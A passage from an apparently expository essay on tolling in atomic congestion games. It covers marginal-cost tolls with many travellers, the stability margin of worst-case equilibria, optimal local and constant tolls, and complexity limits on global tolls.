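because u and v are at most n. The total latency grows in proportion to n, but the possible excess does not. The average journey is therefore within 2 · Σ a/n of the optimum. For 1,000 drivers on Pigou's roads, this is about seven seconds.

Meir and Parkes prove the general result for a fixed network where x · ℓ(x) is convex on every edge. The ratio of total travel time at any equilibrium under marginal-cost tolls to the optimum approaches 1 as the number of travellers grows. The main step in their proof adds an error term for the effect of a single traveller to the tangent inequality used to prove the equivalence. The result also holds when travellers randomise. If everyone is β times as sensitive to tolls as the planner assumed, with β at least 1, the limit of the ratio for affine latencies is at most (1 + β)²/(4β), which is 1.125 when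 β = 2.

In the two-traveller example, the effect of adding travellers depends on how they are added. If we replace each traveller with two who count for half as much, the detours are no longer an equilibrium. With all four on detours, each has a cost of 3.5, and one who switches to their direct route lowers it to 2.5. The direct routes are then the only equilibrium. But if we put 1,000 separate copies of the original network side by side, we have 2,000 travellers and the ratio can still be 3, because at most two travellers can use any edge.

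The worst networks in the table also change as the number of travellers grows, so a traveller's effect on the edges he uses need not shrink. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) makes the same distinction. It also notes, about real populations, that known estimates of how quickly atomic games approach the nonatomic model depend heavily on the game, and that a close match may require a very large number of travellers.

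### How fragile the bad equilibria are

In the example, both travellers are indifferent between staying on the detour and switching. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that in any game that attains the price of anarchy, with or without local tolls, every traveller would bear the same cost if he alone switched to his optimal path. The example suggests why. If the detour were shorter than 2, the travellers would strictly prefer it, and we could lengthen it slightly to increase the total latency without disturbing the equilibrium.

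Hill and colleagues measure how firmly travellers hold to an equilibrium by its stability margin. They add up the extra cost each traveller would bear by switching alone to his optimal path, then divide by the total latency at equilibrium. They extend the linear program to bound the price of anarchy when the margin is at least a given value. In computations with eight travellers and latencies of degree up to three, the bound falls as the margin grows, whether the planner uses no tolls, marginal-cost tolls or the best local tolls. They conclude that equilibria as bad as the worst case are probably rare, and that travellers who randomise among equally good routes would move away from such equilibria.

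This would happen quickly in the example. Once one traveller takes his direct route, the other's cost rises from 3 to 5, and he can cut it to 1 by taking his own direct route.

But an equilibrium can be nearly as bad without being fragile in this sense. Suppose each detour has length 1.5. If both travellers take detours, each has a cost of 2.5, and switching alone would cost 3, so both strictly prefer to stay. The total latency is 5, or 2.5 times the optimum, with a stability margin of 0.2. Without tolls, switching would cost only 2, so they would switch. In general, the ratio in this example is 3/(1 + S), where S is the stability margin, so it falls only gradually as the margin grows.

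Leaving this equilibrium takes an agreement to switch together, or a mistake of the kind that Sandholm's players occasionally make.

### Tolls that do better

The best local tolls charge even a lone traveller, and at first they hardly rise with traffic. For an edge with latency x, Paccagnan and colleagues' recursion gives tolls of about 1.01, 1.02, 1.06 and 1.19 when one, two, three or four travellers use it, compared with marginal-cost tolls of 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the two-traveller example, with no toll on the detours themselves, staying on a detour costs 4.01 and switching costs 3.02, so the bad equilibrium disappears. In the example with three links, the toll makes b cost traveller 1 at least 2.01, so he moves to a, where the cost is 2, leaving b free for traveller 2.

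These tolls improve the worst equilibrium but can rule out the best one. Suppose a single traveller chooses between a road with latency x and a road that always takes 1.5. The toll of 1.01 on the first road sends him to the slower one, while a marginal-cost toll would charge him nothing and leave him on the faster one. Paccagnan and colleagues leave open how much worse a planner does in other cases by optimising for the worst case.

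A constant toll is simpler and, for latencies of low degree, almost as good. For a latency of αx² + βx + γ, the best constant local toll is 3α, which gives a price of anarchy of 16/3. On the two-traveller network, equal constant tolls on a and b don't affect route choice, because every route uses exactly one of these edges.

Global tolls do only slightly better than the best local ones. Caragiannis and colleagues achieved a ratio of 2 for affine latencies in 2010, and Bilò and Vinci extended the result to higher degrees in 2019. For latencies of degree d, their ratio, given in the last column of the table, is the number of ways to divide d + 1 objects into groups, which is a Bell number.

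*In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* shows that no efficiently computable tolls can improve on these ratios unless P = NP. Even a planner who could order everyone onto a path could not efficiently find an assignment with a better guarantee. For a latency function ℓ, the limit is the largest value, over whole numbers x, of

E[P · ℓ(P)] / (x · ℓ(x)),

where P is a random number of travellers with a Poisson distribution of mean x. The fraction compares an edge that x travellers use on average, with random variation, to one that exactly x travellers use. If ℓ(x) = x, it is largest at x = 1, where the average of P² is 2.

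The same paper gives tolls, computed from the whole network, that come as close as we like to this limit. The limit is much lower when the time to cross an empty road makes up most of the travel time. For a latency of αx + β, it is at most 1 + α/(α + β). If a lone driver's own effect on the road accounts for 1 per cent of his travel time, the limit is 1.01, so a planner can find tolls that keep every equilibrium within about 1 per cent of the optimum.
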